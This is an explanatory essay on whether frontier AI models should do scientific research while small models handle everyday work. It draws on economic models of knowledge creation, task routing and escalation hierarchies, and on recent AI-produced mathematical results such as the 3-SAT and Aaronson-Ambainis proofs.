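# Should the largest AI models do scientific research while smaller ones do everyday work?

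## What would be divided, and who proposes it?

In a division of labour between artificial intelligence (AI) models, the most capable would do scientific research, and cheaper, widely deployed ones would do everyday work. Some economists expect markets to produce this division. Some engineers recommend it to companies that want to cut costs, and some writers on AI safety favour it as a precaution.

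In November the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a problem in quantum computing open since 2008. Most known cases in which a quantum computer is exponentially faster than an ordinary one depend on a hidden pattern in the data. The proof shows that on random data, which almost never has such a pattern, the advantage is not exponential. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) credits a research system the company built for itself, which ran copies of an Anthropic model that was not yet public. The system completed a proof on the third day of its run, according to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026), and Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step, accepted it.

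A few months earlier, the software entrepreneur Calvin French-Owen had used GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap and fast OpenAI model, on his email, code and notes. *Small Models Have Arrived* (French-Owen, 2026) reports that a search across thousands of emails cost him tens of cents. A news page personalised for one reader cost about ten cents, compared with about a dollar using the previous generation of models. French-Owen also relays an estimate from a former co-founder, who now runs several companies, that about 95% of the co-founder's own work consists of calls, replies and nudges that keep dozens of matters moving. The rest is what the co-founder calls "IQ 180" work, finding a solution nobody else had thought of, and he says his companies would be dead without a colleague who does it. This is one executive's guess about his own week, but it fairly illustrates the intuition behind the idea.

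### Terms

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it turns an input into an output. Inference is running the trained model to get answers. Anthropic trained the model behind the quantum proof, and PSI's three days of searching were inference. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, relaying a TechCrunch report, identifies the model as an early version of Fable 5.2.

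Providers charge for AI models by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. Big Technology's *What I Got Wrong About Meta’s Muse* gives OpenAI's September 2026 price for GPT-6 Astra as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, compared with $1.25 and $4.25 for Meta's Muse Spark. A model with a high price per token can still do a job cheaply. One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots* recounts a test by the research group Epoch AI in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone for 14 hours and used $251 worth of tokens to build a software package that would have taken a human engineer between 2 and 17 weeks.

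A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time, whether or not the public can use it. Fable 5.2 was already one when PSI and almost nobody else had it. A small model, such as Luna, is much cheaper to run than the frontier models of its day, so which models count as small changes over time. Engineers sometimes prefer a fixed test. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) counts a language model as small if it fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user. In 2025, most models under 10 billion parameters met that test. Luna, which customers reach through OpenAI's servers, might well fail it.

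A specialised model is one trained for a single domain or task, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Open-weight models can be large; Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Distillation means training a small model on a large model's outputs so that it gains some of the larger one's ability. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models, some with as few as 1.5 billion parameters, by training them on text generated by its much larger R1 model.

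### Size, scope and operator

Proposals to divide work between AI models tend to merge three contrasts: size (large or small), scope (general or specialised), and who runs the model. The last contrast is between a single company running the model on its own servers and a diffused system, in which many separate firms, public bodies and individuals each run their own deployment.

A model's size, how specialised it is and who runs it can vary separately, although the usual picture contrasts a large, general, centrally run model with small, specialised, widely distributed ones. Luna is small and general, but every customer depends on OpenAI to run it. Kimi K3 is enormous, but any organisation with enough chips can run a private copy. AlphaFold is highly specialised, and biologists can either use Google DeepMind's server or download a version and run it themselves. People also use large models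 for everyday work. French-Owen almost always picks the most expensive models on sale for coding, which is everyday work for a programmer.

The distinctions matter because each argument for small models usually supports only one of them. On privacy, PYMNTS's *Small AI Models Give Banks a Way to Keep Sensitive Data In-House* describes new models that fit on a laptop or a single chip, so a bank need not send customer data to a cloud vendor. This benefit comes from where the model runs. A bank that moved its work from GPT-6 Astra to Luna would save money but still send its data outside the bank. The development argument is similar. The United Nations University post *Small AI, Big Results* argues for accessible, task-focused tools because the need for infrastructure and specialist staff keeps many people from benefiting from frontier models. A cheap general model on a distant server would lower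 the cost, but users would still depend on remote infrastructure.

### Forecast, advice and policy

People who favour dividing the work may be making any of three claims, and the evidence for one can be useless for another.

In *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (2026), the economist Tom Cunningham distinguishes models that share existing knowledge from models that create new knowledge. He expects markets to divide the work without anyone planning it, with AI companies spending heavily on a few deep problems and selling cheap answers to everything else. David Cox, who heads research on AI models at IBM, gives companies more modest advice, which may not suit every firm. He says in The Economist's *Faith in God-like large language models is waning* that an HR chatbot "doesn't need to know advanced physics".

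A policy would reserve the strongest models for research whatever buyers wanted. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed something similar, a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals, but his proposal restricts how developers build the strongest systems, not who may use them. Governments can certainly withhold a model. According to One Useful Thing, US interventions in 2026 temporarily stopped access to Claude Fable and GPT-5.6. Reserving a model for research would also require someone to decide what counts as research. The forecast that markets will keep frontier models for science can't justify such a rule, because if the forecast were right, the rule would change nothing.

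Writers easily move from one of these claims to another. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* argues that software agents should call small models by default and large ones sparingly. It explicitly presents this position as a statement of where things are heading, not as a recommendation, but a few paragraphs later it says the same shift is, to many, "a Humean moral ought".

Nathan Lambert's market forecast is more detailed than most. He directs Trillium Labs, a non-profit that works on the open science of frontier AI, and founded the newsletter Interconnects. In its early 2026 essay *What comes next with open models*, he expects three classes of model. Closed frontier models will power the strongest agents for coding and other knowledge work. Large open-weight models will compete with them, falling short in many uses but doing very well in many others, including private use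 at little more than the cost of electricity. He thinks developers neglect the third class, small open models. These would be "almost brain-numbingly boring and specific", each good at one to three tasks, and frontier agents would use them as tools. Any task that an agent performs tens or hundreds of times is a candidate, because a small model can be ten times faster and a hundred times cheaper. Lambert does not think open models will catch up in every area. He expects the next gains to come from fields such as law and healthcare, where the training material is not on the public web and rivals cannot easily copy it.

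In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert predicts that closed models will win the markets where one person keeps bringing new problems, and that open models will win repetitive automation. This differs from a split between research and everyday work, because lawyers and programmers at their desks would use frontier models. The most detailed market forecast therefore has frontier models doing a great deal of ordinary office work. In another Interconnects essay, Lambert writes that people who rely on coding agents "will always pay more for the best", and that he would himself pay $2,000 a month. He also expects the leading companies to delay releasing their best models to outside developers, partly to prevent distillation.

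Early evidence supports part of Lambert's prediction. AT&T uses open models for about 25% of its AI work and expects the share to reach 80%, according to American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate*. Big Technology reports figures from the company Ramp showing that frontier models' share of AI spending fell from 53% at the start of August 2026 to 45% a month later. That share has swung both ways before, and Ramp's chief economist attributed the competition to other American models, not open-source ones. Cheaper models may be gaining ground as Lambert expected, but with closed models doing some of the work he expected open ones to do.

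Digital Watch's *Why smaller AI models may be the smarter choice* summarises an argument by Jovan Kurbalija, head of the diplomacy and technology organisation Diplo, that most professional work uses a small vocabulary and familiar patterns of decision, in law and healthcare as much as in administration. He argues that few jobs ever required encyclopaedic knowledge, because expertise lies in procedures, institutions and communities. A small model fitted to an organisation's own documents can therefore draft standard letters, summarise meetings, classify requests and answer questions about house rules. In his view, using a frontier model for these tasks adds cost, heavier governance requirements and dependence on a large platform that collects the organisation's data and know-how. Kurbalija would keep frontier models for complex tasks, though in his own field he assigns the hard part (negotiation,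 persuasion and building trust) to people rather than any model. His argument is weakest where it assumes that work with a narrow vocabulary is easy. A contract clause may use three hundred common words and still depend on an exception that only a good lawyer would notice, and his argument includes no estimate of how often that happens.

### Four assumptions

The case for a divided arrangement, in any of its versions, rests on four assumptions:

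1. Tasks can be sorted. A person or a program has to judge which requests need a frontier model, either by choosing a model before or during the work (routing) or by passing a task upward when a cheaper model fails or is unsure (escalation). A search for an old invoice is easy to place. A customer complaint that turns out to involve a product defect is harder, because nothing in its first line gives it away.

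2. Small models suffice for everyday work. Kurbalija thinks they mostly do. Lambert wants small models to spread, yet his conversations with businesses have left him with the view that the best closed models "are still better at most of the things" companies try.

3. Research needs the largest models. PSI's proof shows that a frontier model was enough for one famous problem. It does not show that a cheaper model would have failed, and AlphaFold is a reminder that a specialised model can also do scientific work.

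4. The capability gap persists. A capability gap is the difference in what two models can do, or the time the weaker one takes to reach the stronger one's present level. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026; One Useful Thing puts the usual lag at 6 to 12 months. Both figures compare the frontier with the strongest open-weight models, some of which are very large. A divided arrangement depends on a different distance, the one between the frontier and whatever is cheap enough to run all day in an ordinary office.

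## Why might finding new knowledge and sharing old knowledge call for different models?

Tom Cunningham forecasts that markets will divide the work, and his argument starts with how developers train language models. Developers traditionally relied on human judgement, training models to give the kind of answers that paid raters or customers marked as good. Cunningham calls the result a knowledge-sharing model. It can match human experts across a huge range of subjects but, with some exceptions, can't surpass them, because people can only reward answers they recognise as good.

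A knowledge-creating model learns from outcomes that a computer can check. For example, it might write a program and earn a reward based on how fast the program runs. Nobody has to know the best program in advance, so human skill doesn't limit how good the model can become. Cunningham illustrates the difference with three people, each of whom does some tasks at a lower cost than the other two. A knowledge-sharing model gives everyone the lowest of the three costs on every task, while a knowledge-creating model reduces the cost of some tasks below that. He describes the two types as ends of a continuum.

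### When more computation helps

One query tells a user roughly what an expert would think about a problem, and Cunningham sees little use in further queries. An earlier note by Cunningham (2025), in *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs*, supplies some mathematics for this. He treats a question as a list of p two-valued features, and the true answer as a weighted sum of those features, with weights that nobody has observed. The model has seen some earlier questions with their answers and works out new answers from them. Its average squared error on a new question is then

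σ²(p − r)

where r is the number of independent questions it has seen (those that are not just combinations of others) and σ² is the variance of the weights. With p = 10 and r = 7, an error of 3σ² remains however long the model thinks. Only new facts raise r.

The formula assumes that the model makes perfect use of everything it has seen, which real models don't. A hard exam question may need long reasoning even if it requires no new facts. The software package that Claude Opus 4.7 built in Epoch AI's test was ordinary engineering, yet the model worked on it for hours. Heavy computation is therefore a poor sign that a task involves discovery, and a company that reserved it for research would lose a lot of everyday work.

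Cunningham argues that the returns to computation stay high for new knowledge, and that using billions of tokens on one problem can be worthwhile if the solution applies widely. Anthropic gives an example from work on the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are spread. An unreleased version of Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When prompted to try again, it coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half and found a new lower bound.

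The whole effort took 31 million output tokens, which would cost about $1,550 at GPT-6 Astra's price. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) relays a similar figure from OpenAI, under $2,000 for each of ten mathematical results, but notes that OpenAI did not reveal how many failed attempts it had paid for. In a larger batch of problems, OpenAI's system solved under 10% of those it tried, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). If one attempt in ten succeeds and each costs $2,000, a solution costs about $20,000. Anthropic's search for weaknesses in cryptography, for which Willison gives a token bill of $100,000, comes closer to Cunningham's billions. A university department could afford these sums, so cost alone may not confine discovery to a few companies, though access to the model might.

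### A few deep problems

Cunningham suggests, half-seriously, that a billion everyday problems reduce to a few dozen deep ones, which he calls canonical problems (elsewhere in the same essay he says one dozen). He does not list them, but he discusses three families: choosing options that satisfy a set of rules, answering questions of fact, and making predictions from data.

A model can then solve an everyday problem by recognising which canonical problem it is an example of and applying the best method known for it. A hospital that draws up a nurses' rota and a university that timetables exams are both choosing options under rules, so a better general method would help both. Cunningham thinks that a reasonably smart model can do the recognising, so he forecasts heavy spending on the canonical methods and cheap answers for each customer. This suggests that small models could do the everyday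 work, although he is writing about spending and never specifies a model's size.

On this view, the more alike people's problems are, the more computation they will pay for. Suppose a search costs $1 million and a better solution is worth $5 to each person who needs it. If a million people share the problem, the solution is worth five times what the search cost. If their problems are unrelated, nobody will pay more than $5, which buys 100,000 output tokens from GPT-6 Astra.

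Everyday problems can look alike and still have little in common that helps solve them. Cunningham (2025) predicts low chatbot use among contact-centre workers, because the questions they face do not resemble those on the public internet. A million refund requests may have the same form, but each answer depends on one company's rules and one customer's records, which no advance on a deep problem would supply.

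Computer science offers better support. One well-known problem, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), counts around 15 to 20 problems equivalent to it, meaning that a substantially faster method for one would give a substantially faster method for all. A similar number of problems are equivalent to finding the shortest routes between every pair of points in a network.

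### What progress on 3-SAT changed

Cunningham's example of a canonical problem is 3-SAT, and in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both made a major advance on it. A 3-SAT problem has n yes-or-no choices and a list of rules. Each rule names up to three conditions, at least one of which must hold. Trying every combination of choices takes 2ⁿ steps, so each extra choice doubles the work. Researchers had long known faster methods, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed number c above zero.

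The new methods break that limit. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main term of the running time as

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

The O hides a constant factor. As n grows, the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n, so it eventually drops below cn for any positive c, though extremely slowly. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, point out that the result is compatible with an older, weaker hypothesis from 1990. If that hypothesis holds, many results derived from the exponential time hypothesis survive with a slightly weaker bound.

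Some of the gain carries over to other problems, as Cunningham's argument requires. For example, the refutation implies faster methods for Vertex Cover, which asks for a small set of points that touches every link in a network. But translating a problem into 3-SAT can lose the gain. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) examines a group of network problems, most of which require the chosen points to form one connected piece. The natural method of expressing that requirement in 3-SAT uses a number of variables proportional to n log n, and at that size the new running time is no better than exponential in n. Progress on one problem can therefore fail to help with another, even when the two are equivalent in the textbook sense.

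These algorithms would not help the hospital produce its rota any sooner either. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated how large a problem must be before Anthropic's method beats the best existing ones. For general 3-SAT, he estimated about 2^(2.2 trillion) variables, then reduced this to 2^(8.6 billion). In the most favourable case he studied, the figure fell to about 2⁴²⁰ rules, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. OpenAI's method needs even larger problems, and both companies say their algorithms are not meant to be run.

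Majdoddin did this work within four days of the announcement, using Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 through Claude Code, a tool that programmers use for everyday coding. So the difference between sharing knowledge and creating it depends at least as much on how a model is used as on which model it is. A company can spend much more on one problem than on another without building two systems.

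### Where thinking cannot replace data

Computation may not solve even a widely shared problem. An automated biologist still needs a laboratory, and Cunningham accepts that the need for experiments will hold back discovery wherever the world has no simple structure. In his draft essay *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, he imagines a researcher who picks a design, observes how well it performs and then picks another. The benefit of intelligence depends on how the results of different designs relate to each other.

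If every result is an independent draw, past results don't help predict the next one, and a genius does no better than anyone else who avoids repeats. Cunningham puts the discovery of new species and the mapping of a genome in this class. In some fields, similar designs perform similarly but distant ones are unrelated, so the nearest known results contain all the useful information, and a fairly simple calculation can extract it. A powerful model becomes valuable when a hidden pattern links distant designs. Cunningham's leading example is protein folding, and he also includes the search for candidate drugs.

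The scheme explains why a research model might be very valuable in one science and worth little in another, but it is less useful for predicting which sciences those are. Cunningham observes that many fields seemed to depend on a vast number of separate factors and were only later found to have a simple structure. The draft's two introductions also make conflicting predictions about "rugged" landscapes. The newer one uses the term for landscapes where only neighbouring results matter, and predicts little need for intelligence there. The older one uses it for agriculture, medical treatment and chip design, and predicts rapid gains in such fields if AI can reveal the landscape. An AI company deciding where to spend $100 million on computation would need to know which description fits.

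### The recipe model

Cunningham sketches a small economic model to show who gains from new knowledge. In it, L people each have one unit of labour, and they all produce the same good. Each person knows some recipes for making the good, and each recipe requires a certain amount of labour per unit produced. The lowest labour requirement anyone can achieve is c1, and the second-lowest is c2.

The person with the best recipe hires everybody else. A worker produces 1/c1 units with that recipe. The runner-up could afford to pay the same worker up to 1/c2, so competition forces the leader to pay that much, and the leader keeps the difference on each of the L − 1 workers:

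output = L/c1

profit = (1/c1 − 1/c2)(L − 1)

With 100 people, c1 = 1 and c2 = 1.25, output is 100. Each worker produces 1 unit and receives 0.8, so the leader keeps 0.2 from each of the 99 workers, for a profit of 19.8. The table compares this starting point with four possible changes.

| What happens | c1 | c2 | Output | Profit | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1.25 | 100 | 19.8 | 0.80 |
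| Everyone learns the best recipe | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| The leader alone improves it | 0.8 | 1.25 | 125 | 44.55 | 0.80 |
| A newcomer finds the better recipe | 0.8 | 1 | 125 | 24.75 | 1.00 |
| Two people find it at once | 0.8 | 0.8 | 125 | 0 | 1.25 |

Sharing the best recipe doesn't increase output, but it moves the leader's profit into everyone else's pay. A better recipe raises output by a quarter whoever finds it, but the workers' share depends on what the runner-up knows. If only the leader finds it, pay stays at 0.8 and the leader keeps the whole gain. If two people find it at once, they compete for workers and raise pay until no profit remains.

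Cunningham concludes that sole ownership of new knowledge is worth far more than shared ownership. He expects AI companies to use their discoveries themselves or license them to partners. He doubts they will offer the technology behind those discoveries through a general-purpose API, which lets any customer's software send requests to a model.

The formulas do not quite support his conclusion. A leader with an enforceable patent on the 0.8 recipe could license it to all 99 others for a royalty of 0.45 each, the difference between the 1.25 they would now produce and the 0.80 they could earn otherwise. That also brings in 44.55, and everybody uses the best method. The owner has to prevent free copying but can still let others use the recipe. Broad licensing of this kind would put new discoveries into everyday products quickly, though licensees would have to pay royalties.

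Cunningham calls the sketch a promissory note and says he is working on a fuller version. He has not yet modelled the market in which companies would sell knowledge, and notes that the results there depend on whether a seller can promise not to sell to anyone else and can stop buyers from passing the knowledge on. The sketch also treats discovery as free. It leaves out tokens, failed attempts and the choice between a large model and a small one, so it cannot show how much a company should spend on research. The forecast of heavy spending on a few problems comes entirely from the claim that people's problems are alike.

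### Did the companies keep their discoveries?

According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's internal model found its 3-SAT proof on 16 October, and the company published it on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, on 26 October. Anthropic announced a nearly identical proof a few hours later. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that Anthropic's model had reached the result on the same day as OpenAI's.

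Both companies shared the method freely, and other researchers used it right away. By 28 October, outside computer scientists had written two simpler proofs, which Fortnow linked to. Carmen Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, soon extended the result to a general model of computers that can guess answers and check them. OpenAI had also released 722 mathematical manuscripts earlier in October.

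This is weak evidence against the prediction that companies will keep new knowledge to themselves. In the recipe model, a discovery earns money by lowering c1, and a method that outperforms others only on problems larger than the universe lowers nobody's costs. The main reward was prestige, which required publication. Even a practical method would have earned little here, because two companies had it at once, as in the last row of the table. Cunningham expects companies to race for patents, and he suspects that much of the resulting exclusivity will be wasteful because someone else would have made the discovery anyway. The coincidence fits this argument rather well, since a patent would have rewarded OpenAI for something that Anthropic found on the same day.

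The companies have been slower to share the tools. Paturi told The Standard, in *Shock, vindication, regret*, that releasing a proof "does not provide equal access to the tools that produced it". In September OpenAI had credited its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, to an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). PSI also made its quantum proof with an Anthropic model that the public could not yet use. Cunningham himself points to a smaller case, a test of how far Claude Opus 4.6 could speed up a piece of code. Anthropic got a 427-fold improvement with experimental supporting software and a 190-fold improvement with its standard version.

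All this fits his view that companies will hold back the means of discovery, but it doesn't establish their motive. A company may delay a release for safety testing, or to prevent rivals from distilling the model, as Nathan Lambert expects. A delay of a few months would also give a company much less exclusivity than permanently withholding the model.

AI companies appear to want to profit directly from discoveries. Google used AlphaEvolve, its system for improving algorithms, to schedule work in its own data centres more efficiently and to speed up training of the model AlphaEvolve runs on. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in January 2026 that AI's move into fields such as drug discovery and energy would come with licensing, intellectual property agreements and prices tied to outcomes. Google's case is the stronger evidence because the company has already acted, while Friar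 was describing plans. OpenAI could also tie prices to outcomes and still sell to every customer who will pay.

Published results are also a biased sample. A company that found a better trading algorithm would have a strong reason to use it in secret, so counting open releases will overstate how often companies share what they find. Contracts that give one customer sole rights to a new drug or material would be a far better test of Cunningham's prediction than theorems are.

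## Which questions should go to the strongest models?

Cunningham's argument is about how much computation to use on a problem. A company with access to two models must also decide which one should answer each question. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) come closest to a formal answer in *Genius on Demand*. They imagine a manager who receives a stream of questions and passes each one to either a routine worker or a genius.

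The routine workers in the paper are people. Agrawal and colleagues bring in AI only as an extra supply of geniuses and never discuss a cheap AI that does routine work, so treating the routine workers as small models and the geniuses as frontier models goes beyond their paper. This is a reasonable way to explore dividing work between large and small models, but some of the results depend heavily on it.

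A routine worker applies existing knowledge, as a paralegal applies precedent to an ordinary case, while a genius works out the answer from scratch. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with a story about the mathematician John von Neumann, who was given a puzzle about two cyclists. They start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly shuttles between them at 15, and the puzzle is to find how far the fly travels before they meet. Most people who solve it notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. Von Neumann answered instantly, and said he had added up the infinite series of trips (12 miles, then 2.4, then 0.48 and so on).

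### A line of questions

Agrawal and colleagues place all questions on a line one unit long, with a single known answer in the middle. A question's distance from that answer, d, runs from 0 to 0.5. Nearby questions have related answers, but the correct answer changes randomly along the line. A guess based on the known answer therefore becomes less accurate with distance, and its average squared error equals d.

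Acting on a guess pays 1 minus the squared error divided by q, and declining to answer pays 0. The number q thus measures how much error the user can tolerate. On average, a routine worker's answer is worth

1 − d/q

for any d up to q. Beyond that point a guess would do more harm than good, so the routine worker declines and contributes nothing.

A genius always finds the exact answer, which is worth 1, but the effort increases with distance from what is known. After subtracting that effort, the answer is worth

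1 − ηd²

where η (eta) sets how quickly the effort grows. Suppose q = 0.25 and η = 2. These values are only illustrative, since Agrawal and colleagues do not estimate either number from data. On a graph, the value of routine work looks like a tent, with its peak at the known answer and straight sides that reach the ground a quarter of a unit away. The value of genius work is a shallow dome that starts at the same peak and is still half as high at the ends of the line.

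| Distance d | Routine worker | Genius | Genius's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.995 | 0.195 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

### Where scarce genius should go

The advantage in the last column is d/q − ηd² when d is at most q, and 1 − ηd² when d is larger. If geniuses are scarce, the manager should rank all questions by this advantage and assign them to geniuses from the top of the list until the geniuses have no time left. A swap argument proves this. If a genius is working on a question with an advantage of 0.5 while a question with an advantage of 0.875 is waiting, swapping the two questions gains 0.375.

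Geniuses should therefore start with questions at the edge of the known, where routine workers give up. The most remote questions come later, because geniuses find them hard too. If there are enough geniuses to answer 18% of all questions, they should take those between about 0.225 and 0.316 from the known answer. Routine workers should answer everything nearer, and nobody answers anything farther away.

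When η is above 1/(2q²), the geniuses' advantage peaks inside the routine workers' territory, so questions there should come before those at the edge. With q = 0.45 and η = 4, for example, the advantage is 0.31 at a distance of 0.28 but only 0.19 at the edge. In such cases, routine workers can attempt almost everything and genius is expensive, so the best use of a genius is to improve on mediocre routine answers.

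Distance on this line doesn't measure how scientific a question is. A customer complaint that turns out to involve a product defect might lie right at the edge, while a chemist's standard calculation lies close to the centre. The rule supports saving a scarce frontier model for questions just beyond what cheaper models can do. It gives no reason to reserve one for science, and in the example it gives the most ambitious questions lower priority than those at the edge.

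### Why abundance ends the division

Agrawal and colleagues then add an unlimited supply of AI geniuses, possibly less efficient than the human ones (a larger η). In the short run, the manager does not reassign the routine workers. The manager gives the AI the questions nobody had time for and the nearer part of the human geniuses' work, and moves the human geniuses to the most distant questions they had been handling.

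In the long run, the manager reconsiders every assignment. An AI genius beats a routine worker at any distance d below 1/(ηq), where d/q is greater than ηd². If η is no higher than 1/q², this range covers everything a routine worker can do, so AI displaces routine work entirely. In the example, that limit is 16, far above the AI's η of 2.

The paper's other assumptions make this outcome hard to avoid. Agrawal and colleagues assume q is less than 0.5, so 1/q² is always more than 4. An AI whose η is 4 or less can answer even the most remote question without a loss, so it will displace routine workers everywhere.

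If the AI's η were 20, it would still outcompete routine workers at every distance below 0.2, leaving them only the questions at distances between 0.2 and 0.25. Those are the hardest questions routine workers can manage, whereas advocates of dividing the work want them to handle the easy ones.

The model therefore weakens the case for permanently dividing work between strong and weak workers. The effort term ηd² approaches zero near the known answer, so a genius needs almost no extra effort to answer an easy question. While geniuses are scarce, using one on easy work means neglecting something harder. Once they are abundant, the model gives no reason to prefer the weaker worker.

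### Adding a price

Real frontier models cost more than small ones even on the easiest questions. Agrawal and colleagues include no such price, so the following extension is not theirs. Suppose an answer from the large model costs c more than one from the small model, where c is a fraction of what a perfect answer is worth. For distances up to 0.25, the large model is then worth using only where

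4d − 2d² > c

The boundary is at d = 1 − √(1 − c/2). At c = 0.2, the small model handles questions within about 0.051 of the known answer, or 10% of them if they are spread evenly along the line. At c = 0.02, it handles 1%. For small premiums, the boundary is close to c times q, so the small model handles fewer questions when the large model gets cheaper or errors become more serious.

Real questions are probably not spread evenly, because people ask the same things repeatedly and many requests resemble ones with known answers. If the average distance were 0.05 rather than 0.25, with distances distributed exponentially, the small model would keep about 64% of questions at the higher premium and 10% at the lower one. How tightly everyday questions cluster matters as much as the price, but it can't be derived from the mathematical model.

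The ratio between two models' prices isn't enough to choose between them, because c also depends on the value of the answer. French-Owen saved about 90 cents on his personalised news page by using a cheap model. That makes c 0.2 for a reader who values a perfect page at $4.50 and 0.02 for one who values it at $45. The second reader should use the expensive model for nearly everything, while a reader who would pay only a dollar should never use it. Lambert's prediction that lawyers and programmers will keep paying for frontier models makes sense because the answers they get are worth a lot.

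The small model's shares are low partly because it is modeled as a worker who can only guess from the nearest known answer. It might be fairer to model it as a less efficient genius, as Agrawal and colleagues do with AI beside human geniuses. Suppose the small model has η = 3 and the large one η = 2. The large model's advantage is then d², which never exceeds 0.25. At c = 0.2, the large model is worth using only beyond a distance of 0.447, so the small model is assigned 89% of evenly spread questions instead of 10%. At c = 0.02, it is assigned 28% instead of 1%.

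Under this second reading, the most remote questions also go to the strongest model, as people who want frontier models for research would expect. So the case for dividing the work depends on how small models handle unfamiliar questions. If they fail abruptly, frontier models should do a great deal of ordinary work, but if they can still reason about such questions, only less efficiently, they can do most work themselves.

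### Scarce capacity acts like a price

A company with free but limited access to a frontier model should sort its questions exactly as it would if it had to pay. A quota that covers 18% of questions leads to the same assignment as a premium of 0.8, and one that covers 73% leads to the same assignment as a premium of 0.5. As the quota grows to cover every question, the implied price falls to zero and no questions go to the small model.

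In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a published comment on *Genius on Demand*, Garicano (2025) examines whether computing capacity stays scarce. Garicano supposes that a solved problem is worth 1 and that AI solves a share z of the problems it attempts. If there are more problems than computers can attempt, a unit of computing capacity earns z. If there is more capacity than problems, some of it is idle and the price of capacity falls to zero. The income then goes to whoever owns the problems.

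People can also create problems for AI to work on. This has what Garicano calls a "packaging cost", because someone has to specify the job, provide the right data, check the result and make it safe to pay for. If this cost is less than z, entrepreneurs keep creating work until capacity is scarce again, and the price of capacity settles at z minus the packaging cost. With z = 0.8 and a packaging cost of 0.5, that price is 0.3. If the packaging cost is 0.8 or more, nobody creates new work and the glut persists.

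Garicano writes about people's jobs and considers only one AI, but his reasoning applies to small models too. A large model costs more to use than a small one, and the difference is roughly the extra computation multiplied by the price of computation. A lasting glut of computation would eliminate that difference, and people would then use small models only for other reasons, such as speed or privacy. If new uses for computation kept appearing, the difference would remain, and so would the division of work between large and small models.

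The need for accountability helps protect routine workers from being replaced, but it doesn't protect small models. Garicano points out that radiologists' pay and the demand for them are at record highs, although AI had beaten them on some benchmarks by 2017. Real cases vary and somebody has to accept liability, so hospitals keep a person in each post. Nobody needs a small model for its accountability, so a company can drop it as soon as a large one is just as cheap and fast.

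### Passing problems upward

Agrawal and colleagues assume that a manager knows where every question lies before anyone tries to answer it. Older work in economics does not. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) showed that a hierarchy is a natural arrangement when it is hard to match problems with the people who can solve them. Production workers learn to handle the easiest or most common problems, and specialists deal with the exceptions. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, said in 1924 that he worked "fairly hard, but on exceptions."

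Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to such a hierarchy. A worker with knowledge z solves a share z of problems and takes the rest to a more knowledgeable solver. Each request uses up a fraction h of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. One solver can therefore support

n = 1 / (h(1 − z))

workers. If h = 0.5 and workers solve 80% of problems, a solver can support ten of them. If workers solve 90%, the number doubles to 20. A better small model would save a frontier model's time in the same way.

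In Ide and Talamàs's main model, all AI agents have the same knowledge, so no firm would use AI as both worker and solver, because an AI solver couldn't solve any problem that an AI worker had failed to solve. In an extension with several AI systems, they find that only the most advanced one remains in use if all need similar amounts of computation. A weaker one can coexist with it if it needs substantially less, and they give GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku as examples. Adding a price to *Genius on Demand* gives a similar result. If a stronger model can do everything a weaker one can, the weaker one is worth using only when it is cheaper.

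Small models are much more useful in a hierarchy than in the line of questions, as some simple arithmetic (also not in the paper) shows. Suppose a small model costs 0.1 per problem, a large one costs 1, and the small model solves 60% of problems. Trying the small model first costs 0.1 on every problem plus 1 on the 40% it fails, for an average of 0.5, which is half the cost of using the large model throughout. Trying it first saves money as long as its success rate is higher than its relative price, so 11% would be enough here.

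The results differ because answers in a hierarchy are either right or wrong, and the worker can tell which. On the line, a routine answer is often slightly worse than a genius's, and nothing shows that it is worse. A program that must pass a set of tests is close to the hierarchy case. A legal letter that omits a useful argument is closer to the line, because the client may never find out.

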